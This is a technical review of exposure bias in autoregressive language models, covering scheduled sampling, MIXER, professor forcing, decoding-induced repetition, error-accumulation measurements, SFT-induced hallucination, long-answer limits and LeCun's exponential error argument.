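Suppose that half the texts in a dataset are "New York" and the other half "Los Angeles". Teacher forcing will teach a network that "New" and "Los" are equally likely openings, that "York" always follows "New" and that "Angeles" always follows "Los". Scheduled sampling keeps the true first word with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise puts in the network's own, which is "New" or "Los" with equal probability whatever the gold text is. After such a replacement, the context "Los" comes with the target "York" as often as with "Angeles". Writing $P$ for the true probabilities, the best prediction under this loss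 is

$$Q(\text{second} \mid \text{first}) = \epsilon\, P(\text{second} \mid \text{first}) + (1-\epsilon)\, P(\text{second}).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the ideal network follows "Los" with "York" a quarter of the time, so a quarter of its outputs are "Los York" or "New Angeles", which never occur in the data. With $\epsilon = 0$, half of its outputs are these pairs, because the network has learned only how common each word is in each position and ignores the words before it. Huszár remarked that such a network would use its hidden state as a simple counter. It would recover easily from mistakes because earlier words would not affect later ones.

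How much this matters depends on the task. If the input already determines every token, then $P(\text{second} \mid \text{first})$ and $P(\text{second})$ are the same and there is nothing to distort. That fits the good result in speech and the collapse in captioning, where one picture has many valid captions. It doesn't explain parsing, where training on the network's own symbols alone often produced invalid trees even though most sentences have just one parse. In parsing, the network probably struggled to learn because the contexts it trained on were nonsense at first.

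Scheduled sampling had nevertheless helped win a competition. Huszár guessed that training had passed a better solution on its way to the wrong optimum and had stopped before getting there.

Huszár also doubted the original diagnosis. Teacher forcing minimizes the KL divergence from the data to the model, which heavily penalizes a model for giving low probability to anything that occurs in the data, but only mildly for producing things that do not. For example, if the data contains "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally often, and a network is too simple to let its second word depend on its first, the likelihood is highest when the network gives each of the two possible words in each position a probability of one half. Half its outputs are then nonsense pairs such as "New Angeles". Minimizing the divergence from model to data instead would make the network always write "New York" or always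 write "Los Angeles", which loses half the variety but makes every output a real city. The nonsense comes from the loss and the limits of the network, not from an accumulation of errors. Huszár concluded that the reversed divergence suits a text generator better, though it is hard to minimize directly because that requires the true probability of whatever the model writes.

### MIXER's gradual change to rewards

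Ranzato and colleagues avoided fixed targets by scoring the whole output. They let the network write a sequence $\hat{y}$, gave it a reward $r(\hat{y})$ for its overlap with the gold text, and minimized the negative of the expected reward:

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(\hat{y})\big].$$

They used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. It compares the reward for a finished sequence with the reward expected at each step, which a small additional predictor estimates from the hidden state. The update makes the chosen word more probable if the actual reward is higher than expected, and less probable if it is lower. A network that writes "I took a walk" is rewarded for its overlap with the reference sentence and is not required to produce a fifth word.

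REINFORCE alone failed. With about 10,000 words to choose from at each step, an untrained network practically never writes a sentence that earns a useful reward, and Ranzato and colleagues could not get the training to converge in a reasonable time. Their method, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), begins with a network that can already write:

1. Train by teacher forcing for 20 to 25 passes through the data. This is the cross-entropy part of the name.
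2. For the next five passes, keep teacher forcing for all but the last two or three words of each sequence. The network writes those itself, and REINFORCE trains them with the reward for the whole sequence.
3. Extend the part that the network writes by another two or three words, and train for five more passes.
4. Repeat step 3 until the network writes the whole sequence.

Combining the two losses without this gradual extension did not work either. Recent work on reasoning models uses a similar split between a reference beginning and a rewarded continuation. For example, *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) studies how long the beginning should be.

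The experiments covered writing headlines from the first sentence of a news story, translating German talks into English, and captioning MSCOCO images. The reward for headlines was ROUGE-2, which counts how many of the word pairs in the reference appear in the output. The other two tasks used BLEU. The scores below are for output generated by taking the most probable word at each step. "Blended input", another method from the same paper, feeds the network a weighted mixture of its own most probable words and keeps the gold targets.

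| Task | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | Blended input | MIXER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU-4) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
| Captions (BLEU-4) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

MIXER scored highest on all three tasks. Scheduled sampling achieved most of MIXER's gain in translation but did worse than teacher forcing on headlines. Blended input, which also exposes the network to its own predictions, didn't improve the score on any task by more than a few hundredths of a point.

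It is hard to say how much of MIXER's advantage came from removing exposure bias, because MIXER changes both the training contexts and the objective, and it trains on the same metric used in the test. In the main experiments, teacher forcing scored 8.16 BLEU, MIXER with a BLEU reward scored 9.32, and MIXER with a ROUGE-2 reward scored only 5.80. Both versions of MIXER trained on the network's own text, but the one rewarded for ROUGE-2 had a lower BLEU score than teacher forcing, so the choice of reward evidently mattered a great deal. Developers later applied reinforcement learning to language models on a far larger scale, mostly with other kinds of reward.

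### Professor forcing

Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, accepted Huszár's criticism but thought the improvements from scheduled sampling showed that teacher forcing did need fixing. Their method has neither a word-by-word target for the network's own text nor a reward. It runs the recurrent network in two modes, once on gold text and once on its own output, and trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell from the hidden states which mode produced them. The generator trains on the usual loss plus a term that is low when the discriminator takes its free-running states for teacher-forced ones:

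$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{data}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log D(b(\hat{y}))\big].$$

Here $b(\hat{y})$ is the hidden states during free running, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that they came from gold text. A network that had learned the true probabilities would produce the same distribution of states whether it was running freely or reading gold text, so this extra term, unlike scheduled sampling, does not pull the network away from those probabilities.

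Professor forcing helped mainly on long sequences. Lamb and colleagues trained a handwriting generator on stretches of 50 pen movements, enough for a few letters, and then had it generate 1,000. In 768 comparisons, volunteers preferred the professor-forced sample 77% of the time. For synthetic chanting, with 4,000 sound values per example, listeners rated the professor-forced samples 2.20 on average on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 1.30 for teacher forcing. The network's hidden states during training and generation also became more similar.

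On text the effect was small. A model that predicted one character at a time improved from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character but took three times as long to train, and a model that predicted whole words did not improve. Speech synthesis did not improve either when the training sequences had fewer than 100 steps. This pattern is consistent with the harm from a model's own mistakes growing with length. But the handwriting generator was also producing sequences 20 times as long as those it had trained on, and a network can fail at unfamiliar lengths even if its own mistakes do no damage.

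### The cost of sampling in Transformers

Scheduled sampling added almost no computation to the training of recurrent networks, because they process a sequence one token at a time anyway. Transformers can process all the gold contexts of a sequence at once, but not if each context depends on a word the model has yet to produce. In *Parallel Scheduled Sampling*, Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues (2019) measured 47 training steps per second for teacher forcing on a small dialogue model and 0.13 for the original form of scheduled sampling.

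Their faster version first runs the model on the gold text and draws a word for every position at once. It then mixes these words into the gold text and trains on the result, at 35 steps per second. Variants are still used outside ordinary text generation. *AURAL* (2026) trains a speech model with two such passes, and *SMORE* (2026) uses scheduled sampling to limit accumulated error in simulations of physical systems.

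The gains for text were modest. Replacing half the words in one parallel pass raised the dialogue model's average BLEU from 14.11 to 14.55. On summarization with beam search, the parallel method raised a medium-sized Transformer's ROUGE-2 from 24.74 to 25.19. A larger Transformer, which also worked with longer texts, scored lower with the parallel method (30.35) than with plain teacher forcing (30.98).

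## The dispute over whether exposure bias matters, 2019 to 2022

By 2019, Transformers trained with plain teacher forcing wrote well enough that replacing it seemed less urgent. For example, the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released that year could write impressive news stories, but under some settings they ended up repeating the same phrase over and over. Some researchers blamed exposure bias for this repetition, while others tried to measure exposure bias directly and found very little.

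### Greedy decoding, beam search and sampling

Whether GPT-2 repeated itself depended on the decoding method, which is the rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, beam search keeps several probable candidates, and plain sampling draws each token according to its probability.

Other methods adjust the probabilities before drawing. A temperature $t$ divides the raw scores $u_i$ that the model gives to the tokens:

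$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}.$$

A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the more likely tokens, and one above 1 makes the choice more random. Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value $p$, so the set is small when a few tokens hold most of the probability and large when it is spread over many.

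Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* and compared it with older decoding methods. They had a GPT-2 model with 762 million parameters continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens, and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also calculated the perplexity of each kind of text, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A perplexity of 12 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

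| Source of the text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Nucleus sampling, $p = 0.95$ | 0.36% | 13.13 |

Repetition loops sustain themselves because a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated. Holtzman and colleagues found this effect for nearly all phrases, including randomly chosen ones. After a few repetitions, greedy decoding keeps producing the same phrase indefinitely. This looks like error accumulation, since a flaw in the context makes the next flaw more likely. Reasoning models of the mid-2020s still fall into such loops.

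### Why the likeliest text is poor text

But greedy decoding can produce repetition even from a perfect model. A perfect model of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time gives heads a probability of 0.6 on every toss, so greedy decoding writes a hundred heads in a row. That is the most probable sequence of a hundred tosses, yet the real coin would produce it only about once in $10^{22}$ attempts. Exposure bias can't be the cause, because earlier tosses have no effect on later ones and the model is right in every context.

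When people write, they often choose words that are not the most predictable. Holtzman and colleagues suggested that this is inherent in communication, since there is little point in telling readers what they already expect. They therefore doubted that larger models trained on the same loss would stop repeating themselves under greedy decoding.

Plain sampling fails in the opposite way. In a given context, tens of thousands of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary make no sense, and the model gives each of them slightly too much probability. If these tokens had a combined probability of 1% at each step, about 87% of 200-token passages would contain at least one. Holtzman and colleagues argue that the model struggles to return to normal text after such a token. That is a claim about exposure bias, but the high perplexity of sampled text doesn't prove it, because the odd tokens may raise the perplexity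 even if the model recovers after them.

Nucleus sampling removes most of these tokens. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason why such methods work, proving that discarding all tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in real text.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, attributed repetitive output to the training loss. In greedy continuations by a Transformer they had trained, 43% of short word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. When the model was given only human text as context, its top prediction repeated one of the previous 128 words 62% of the time, whereas the true next word did so 49% of the time. Exposure bias does not explain this difference, because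 the model was not conditioned on its own output. However, even a perfect model might show some of it, since the most probable next word is often a common one like "the".

Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$-\sum_{c \in C} \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(c \mid \text{context})\big).$$

$C$ is a set of tokens that the model should avoid, and the term grows as the model makes them more probable. In one version, the contexts are gold text and $C$ contains all earlier tokens except the correct next one. In the other, the model writes a continuation, and $C$ contains the tokens that belong to repeated phrases. Both versions reduced repetition, and the second needed fewer than 1,500 training updates. Human judges preferred the resulting text, generated with beam search, to nucleus samples from an ordinary model. Since the first version helped without showing the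 model any of its own output, lack of exposure to that output can't be the only cause of repetition.

### Self-recovery from scrambled contexts

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reasoned in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* that if exposure bias harms a model's output, the model should write noticeably better after a passage of human text than after one it wrote itself, and the difference should grow with the length of the passage.

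Tianxing He and colleagues trained a 16-layer Transformer on half of a large collection of Wikipedia articles and kept the other half for comparison. The model then wrote 20 words after passages of real text, its own text, and real text with the words shuffled. They scored the new words with BLEU, using real articles as references, and divided the score after real text by the score after each other kind of text. A ratio of 1 means that the other text did not lower the score.

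BLEU doesn't measure whether a continuation fits its context, so He and colleagues ran a second test with an artificial expert. The expert, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, generated a training set for a 4-layer learner. Because the expert was a model, they could calculate the correct next-word probabilities after any passage. They measured how far the learner's probabilities were from the expert's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. In this test, they divided the distance after the learner's own text, or after shuffled text, by the distance after the expert's text.

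| Ratio | After 20 words | After 40 words | After 60 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU, model's own text | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1.001 |
| BLEU, shuffled text | 1.059 | 1.082 | 1.102 |
| Distance from expert, learner's own text | 1.019 | 1.013 | 1.011 |
| Distance from expert, shuffled text | 1.885 | 1.869 | 1.886 |

Using a model's own text as context did almost no harm on either measure, and the harm did not grow with length. Passages of 80 or 100 words gave similar results. Severe damage to the context did matter, and replacing 30% of the words in a real passage with random ones lowered the BLEU score by about 10%. But the effect of a shuffled passage faded when the model wrote for a while before He and colleagues scored its text. They called this self-recovery and suggested that it counteracts any accumulation of errors.

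Human ratings showed a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 5, the quality of the new text averaged 3.61 after 60 words of real text and 3.59 after 60 words of the model's text. For consistency with the context, the averages were 3.93 and 3.80. This gap of about 3% was also about the same at all lengths. He and colleagues expected some gap because the model's passages were worse and so harder to continue sensibly.

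These tests could miss the errors that matter most in an answer. If a model writes "The capital is Lyon" and continues with a fluent sentence about Lyon's rivers, the second sentence would score well for quality and for fitting its context, although it builds on the mistake. Recovering from shuffled words is a different skill from correcting such a mistake, since a model can recover by ignoring the shuffled words. He and colleagues acknowledged a related limit, that a model that ignores all context and picks words by frequency alone would show no exposure bias. They used only sampling, so their results do not conflict with the loops that others found under greedy decoding.

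### Schmidt's argument that the problem is generalization

In *Generalization in Generation*, Schmidt (2019) objected to the idea that teacher forcing is a questionable shortcut. A text's likelihood is the product of each token's probability given the true tokens before it, so maximizing the likelihood of the training texts requires conditioning on those true tokens. A sufficiently flexible model trained this way could match the training distribution exactly.

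On this view, exposure bias arises because the training data are finite and the model has to generalize to contexts outside them. Likelihood on a test set measures this generalization only partly. Two models can give the test sentences the same probabilities, yet one generates better text because it assigns its remaining probability to good new sentences while the other assigns it to nonsense. Schmidt therefore described exposure bias as poor generalization by some standard other than likelihood, a standard that researchers usually leave unstated.

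Schmidt concluded that most proposed cures for exposure bias are forms of regularization. The random-word experiments with scheduled sampling support this, since training with random words gave part or all of the benefit of training with the model's own words. Exposure bias remains a problem even if it is described as one of generalization, because the model's own mistakes are a particular kind of unfamiliar context. A model may generalize well to new questions and badly to its own wrong answers. Schmidt's argument implies that researchers should test whether training on the model's own output helps more than equally strong regularization of another kind.

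Schmidt also expected exposure bias to matter less in tasks like translation, where the source sentence still guides the model regardless of what it has already written. Experiments the following year showed a case where that guidance fails.

### Hallucinated translations

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English translation model on medical texts and tested it on law, computing, subtitles and the Koran. Translation models often hallucinate on unfamiliar material, producing fluent text unrelated to the source. The model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it." It translated a verse telling the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", a warning found in medicine leaflets.

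They compared teacher forcing with minimum risk training, which continues from a teacher-forced model and trains it on its own translations. For each source sentence $x$, the model produces a set $S(x)$ of four candidates, and training lowers their expected error:

$$\sum_{\tilde{y} \in S(x)} \tilde{P}(\tilde{y} \mid x)\, \Delta(\tilde{y}, y).$$

$\tilde{P}$ is the model's probability for a candidate, rescaled so that the four add up to 1, and $\Delta$ is 1 minus the candidate's BLEU score against the gold translation $y$.

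Two native speakers of German judged the translations. On medical texts, the teacher-forced models hallucinated in only 1 to 2% of cases. The table gives the rates on the other subjects for the better of two teacher-forced models, with different numbers of beam search candidates. Beam search with one candidate is greedy decoding.

| Training | 1 candidate | 4 candidates | 50 candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
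| Teacher forcing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| Followed by minimum risk training | 24% | 26% | 32% |

Minimum risk training barely changed the BLEU score on medical texts (from 58.9 to 58.8), but it raised the average on the other subjects from 11.2 to 12.0. It also improved a German-to-Romansh model trained on legal texts by 0.7 points on blogs, but not on legal texts. If the method helps only on unfamiliar texts, that would explain why earlier researchers, who mostly tested on familiar ones, disagreed about how much it helps.

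However, most of the hallucinations remained, and as with MIXER, part of the improvement may have come from rewarding whole translations. Wang and Sennrich concluded only that exposure bias is partly responsible for the hallucinations.

Their analysis of token probabilities is more direct evidence. They fed the teacher-forced model the correct translation of each non-medical sentence and, separately, a random medical sentence of the same length, and recorded the probability of each token. The model clearly favored the correct translation for the first few tokens, then gave both texts similar probabilities. A translation that starts like a package leaflet can therefore continue like one, because the model relies on the English words so far and hardly uses the German source. This also explains why more beam search candidates made translations worse. With more candidates, a hallucination is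 more likely to survive the first few tokens, and then its total probability can overtake that of a good translation. After minimum risk training, the probability gap between correct and random sentences was wider at later tokens.

### Regret in GPT-2's continuations

Arora and colleagues wanted a measure that came from the theory of imitation learning. Arora and colleagues used regret, the learner's total loss on its own rollouts minus the expert's. With the KL divergence from expert to model as the loss at each token, the expert's own loss is zero, and the regret over the first $l$ tokens is

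$$R(l) = \sum_{t=1}^{l} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^t_{\text{model}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(o(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big].$$

Let $\epsilon(l)$ be the average of the same divergence over the first $l$ tokens when the expert writes the context. If the model did equally well in both kinds of context, the regret would be $l\,\epsilon(l)$. The excess accumulated error is the percentage by which it is higher:

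$$\text{excess}(l) = \frac{R(l) - l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)} \times 100\%.$$

The excess is positive but constant if conditioning on the model's own text worsens its prediction of every token by the same amount, regardless of position, but it rises with length if errors accumulate.

The learner was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. Arora and colleagues used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles as the expert, because nobody can calculate the probabilities with which Wikipedia's human writers chose their words. The learner continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512 tokens. Arora and colleagues reported that regret divided by $\epsilon(l)$ grew nearly quadratically with length and the excess grew nearly linearly. They also compared decoding methods.

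| Decoding method | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 69.72% | 81% |
| Greedy | 60.96% | 90% |
| Nucleus sampling, $p = 0.94$ | 48.71% | 22% |
| Plain sampling | 39.37% | 19% |
| Top-k sampling, $k = 100$ | 35.37% | 17% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 24.75% | 16% |

In human text, about 3% of four-token sequences were repeats. Among the sampling methods, those with less excess error also produced less repetition, while both deterministic methods had high excess error and produced highly repetitive text. Arora and colleagues took this as evidence that error accumulation causes degenerate text.

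They also argued that perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, does not capture the problem. Log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error per token in gold contexts, but only 0.4003 with regret divided by length. The first correlation is high almost by definition, because log perplexity on gold text is that average error plus a constant. The second is lower because perplexity is never computed on the model's own text. However, both correlations compare different lengths of text from one model, so they do not show whether a model with lower perplexity than another also accumulates fewer errors.

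### Problems with the inference

The measurements are evidence that errors accumulate, but more mildly than "nearly quadratic" suggests. If the excess for greedy decoding rises steadily to 61% at 512 tokens, going from 256 to 512 tokens multiplies the total error by about 2.5, compared with 2 for linear growth and 4 for purely quadratic growth. The classical worst case, $T^2\epsilon$, would mean an excess of about 51,000% at this length. That bound doesn't strictly apply, because it assumes that the loss at each step is at most 1, and the KL divergence has no upper limit.

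The stand-in expert is a weaker point. After a few hundred tokens of GPT-2's output, the context may be a loop or a jumble unlike anything in Wikipedia, and the fine-tuned model is not a reliable standard for how to continue it. The measure then records disagreement between two models, which is not necessarily error. This could exaggerate the problem if fine-tuning arbitrarily changed how the expert handles strange contexts. It could also hide the problem, because a good writer would break out of a loop, but the expert is also a GPT-2 model and probably assigns a high probability to another repetition, so the learner gets a good score for repeating itself.

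The learner was also not a clone of this expert. It was the ordinary GPT-2, trained on web pages, whereas the expert had additional training on Wikipedia. Gold text in the learner's context would keep it writing in the style of an encyclopedia, but after hundreds of tokens of its own output, it may have drifted toward the style of a blog. The two models' predictions would then diverge more with length simply because the models were trained on different kinds of text. He et al. avoided this problem by training their learner on text from the expert.

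Arora and colleagues further reasoned that decoding doesn't affect $\epsilon$, and that the differences between decoding methods therefore rule out training as a cause of degenerate text. That doesn't follow, because all six methods use the same trained model, so comparing them can't show whether different training would help. When Welleck and colleagues changed the training, repetition under greedy decoding fell. The coin example shows that decoding can do damage without any excess error. A perfect copy of the expert has zero divergence in every context, but greedy decoding still makes it write only heads.

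The ranking of the sampling methods is also suspicious. The most random method, a temperature of 1.2, had the lowest excess error, although Holtzman and colleagues had found that plain sampling from a larger GPT-2 was already too random. Holtzman and colleagues also scored methods by combining human judgments with a statistical test of diversity, and nucleus sampling reached 0.97 while plain sampling reached 0.67. Arora and colleagues found more excess error for nucleus sampling than for plain sampling, so a low excess doesn't guarantee better text. Perhaps two models' predictions are more similar after a very random context because neither model can do much better than predict common words.

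Length explains part of the disagreement with He and colleagues, who stopped at about 100 words. If the excess for plain sampling rises steadily to 39% at 512 tokens, the extra error on the 60th token would be about 9%. That is well above the roughly 1% that He and colleagues measured after 60 words, but they used a different divergence and their learner had been trained on the expert's text. Neither experiment is much evidence about models trained to answer questions, where a wrong statement can matter more than awkward style.

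### The excess error in distillation research

Researchers in distillation, which trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher, still used the measure in 2026. Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DistillLens*, used the teacher as the expert and found that their method lowered the excess compared with standard distillation. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, applied the measure to models that answer questions about images, and reported that the gap between errors in training and errors in use widened with length. The teacher is a more natural expert than a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2, because the student was trained to match the teacher. But Dhakal and colleagues attribute the excess solely to the student's drift, which assumes that the teacher's probabilities remain reliable after the student makes mistakes.

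Researchers also still make worst-case arguments. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives quadratic error growth for a distilled student and presents this as proof of exposure bias, but a worst case does not show how students behave in practice.

*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila et al., 2026) measured exposure bias by subtracting the student's error after the teacher's text from its error after its own text. It compared students trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities with students also trained on single tokens drawn from those probabilities. Adding the drawn tokens increased the student's error after the teacher's text but reduced the difference by a larger amount, so the error after the student's own text fell. The student also scored higher on benchmarks.

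Their explanation is that errors matter much more at some tokens than at others. Writing a minus sign instead of a plus sign can ruin a calculation, while writing "great" instead of "excellent" usually changes nothing. They define a token's risk as how much the student's error would rise over the text if that token were forced at one step and the teacher wrote everything else. An average over all tokens, such as the excess error, can be about the same for a text with one wrong sign and a text with a few unusual adjectives.

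## Instruction tuning and the claim that long answers must fail, 2022 to 2026

The GPT-2 experiments measured how well a model continued an encyclopedia article. By 2022 OpenAI was turning its models into assistants by cloning answers that people had written as training data, so how well a model answered questions mattered more. Critics soon blamed cloning for several of these assistants' faults, including some unrelated to exposure bias.

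### InstructGPT's demonstrations

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for the SFT dataset. Some prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model. The contractors wrote others, because at first few people gave GPT-3 prompts that looked like instructions.

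Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on these answers for 16 passes through the data. The loss on held-out answers began to get worse after the first pass, which would normally be a reason to stop, but they continued because further passes improved human ratings of the model's own answers. The two measures could have disagreed even without exposure bias. A model that has partly memorized its training answers assigns too much probability to particular wordings, so its loss rises when held-out answers use different ones, even if the answers it writes are as good as before.

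Two more stages followed. Contractors ranked four to nine of the model's responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which response a contractor would prefer. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model wrote complete responses to another 31,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model. A penalty at each token kept its probabilities from moving too far from the SFT model's, so the cloned policy still shaped the final one.

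Contractors preferred the SFT model to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt, and preferred the PPO model to both. They chose the largest InstructGPT over the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Like MIXER, the PPO stage changed both the training contexts and the objective, so these comparisons don't show how much of its benefit came from training on the model's own text.

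Developers still begin this sequence with SFT, but they now use far more data. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, estimate that SFT datasets had millions of tokens in the InstructGPT period and now have up to hundreds of billions, about as many as were used in all of GPT-3's pretraining.

### Facts the model does not know

In a talk at Berkeley in April 2023, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of InstructGPT's developers, argued that behavior cloning can teach a model to make things up. Suppose a contractor writes an answer that correctly names the engineer who built a bridge. If the model learned the name in pretraining, the example teaches it to state the fact when asked. If the model did not learn the name, training can reduce the loss only by making it memorize this one name or by making it more likely to name some engineer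 when it has not learned who built a bridge.

The answer "I don't know" has the opposite problem, because it trains a model that has already learned the name to withhold it. The right target depends on what the model has learned, which the contractor can't see. Schulman saw reinforcement learning as a remedy, because rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones can train the model to answer only when its confidence is high enough.

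This knowledge mismatch is a different fault from exposure bias, because the model can invent an engineer in the first words of its answer, when its context contains only the user's question. DAgger wouldn't fix it, since the expert who labels the model's contexts would again supply facts that the model lacks.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on short factual questions. They asked a pretrained model each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced it. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and recorded how many examples of each kind it had learned and how well it answered new questions.

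The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it got more of the other questions wrong, including ones it could have answered from pretraining. A linear fit described the results well. From a baseline accuracy of 36.9%, fully learning a dataset of only known facts added 7.3 percentage points, and fully learning one of only unknown facts subtracted 8.3. Stopping early avoids much of the damage because the unknown facts take longer to learn. InstructGPT's 16 passes would have given a model plenty of time to learn them.

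*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes two later findings about the mechanism. When a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, its response imitates the fine-tuning responses for unknown facts. A name the model learned as a new answer also becomes more probable in unrelated contexts.

### Defending a wrong first answer

Some false statements do come from the model's own earlier words. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Muru Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working them out, such as whether a four- or five-digit number is prime. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then explained. ChatGPT was wrong on about 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on about 83%. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers looked for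 questions the models would get wrong.

After wrongly calling a number composite, a model would go on to list factors for it. When the researchers asked about such a claim by itself in a new conversation, for example whether the number was divisible by 13, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own false claims as false and GPT-4 recognized 87%. So the models made most of these claims because a wrong answer was already in the context, not because they lacked the knowledge.

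Behavior cloning may explain why models justify their own wrong answers. In good demonstrations, the explanation after a "No" always supports the "No", because the expert's answer was right. A model that has copied this pattern perfectly will also write a supporting explanation when its "No" is wrong.

This is a kind of harm from exposure bias that the tests with shuffled Wikipedia text could not detect. It is weaker evidence of error accumulation, because the answers were short and the researchers did not measure whether errors grew faster than the length of the answer. The models made far fewer mistakes when the prompt told them to reason step by step before answering, though they still gave justifications for some wrong steps. Reasoning models now reason before answering by default.

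### Answers longer than any demonstration

Assistants of the early 2020s could read 100,000 tokens or more, but when a user asked for a 10,000-word article, they usually stopped before 2,000 words. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traced this to the SFT data, a simpler cause than the accumulation of errors. The researchers trained the same base model on three versions of a dataset, removing responses longer than 500 words from the first, 1,000 from the second and 2,000 from the third.

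| Longest response in training | Longest response the model wrote |
| --- | --- |
| 500 words | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | about 1,800 words |

The end marker explains much of this. In the first dataset, it always appeared by the 500th word, so a model trained on that data would probably learn to predict it by then, even if the answer so far contained no mistakes.

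To raise the limit, Bai and colleagues had an existing model plan long texts and write them one section at a time. They added 6,000 of these texts, between 2,000 and 32,000 words long, to the SFT data. The resulting models wrote more than 10,000 words in a single response without losing quality. Evidently the models could already produce long text before this training, but had learned from short demonstrations to stop early.

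An experimenter can separate this length mismatch from exposure bias by giving a model the first 5,000 words of a flawless article. The context then contains no mistakes, so exposure bias can't cause errors at first, but a model that was never trained on responses that long may still stop immediately. The handwriting generator in the professor forcing experiments had both problems.

### LeCun's exponential formula

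Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a much more general claim in talks in early 2023. He argued that any model that writes one token after another is bound to fail on long answers. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the response outside the set of correct answers, independently of the other tokens, and nothing written later can bring it back. Then the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

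$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n,$$

which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. LeCun concluded that developers could not fix this without a major redesign.

Write $p = 1-e$ for the probability that a single step goes well. To find the length at which the model succeeds half the time, set $p^n = 1/2$ and take logarithms of both sides, which gives $n \ln p = -\ln 2$ and therefore

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln p}.$$

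| Probability $p$ that a step goes well | Length with 50% success | Success over 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 90% |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate lets answers grow ten times longer before half of them are wrong. A model that errs on one token in a thousand would get half of its 693-token answers wrong, and 693 tokens is only about a page of text.

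Under this formula, the expected number of errors, $en$, is proportional to length, so the formula doesn't describe compounding errors, although people often cite it that way. The probability of success falls exponentially because a single error anywhere fails the whole answer. Nothing in the formula is specific to cloning or exposure bias, and it applies equally to a person who gets each line of a long calculation right 99 times in 100 and never checks.

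### Testing the premises

The formula needs less independence than LeCun assumed. Let $e_t$ be the probability of an error at step $t$ when everything before it is right. If every error is fatal, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1-e_t)$$

whether or not the errors are independent, by the ordinary rule for multiplying conditional probabilities. The exponential decline comes from assuming that $e_t$ is the same at every step and for every question.

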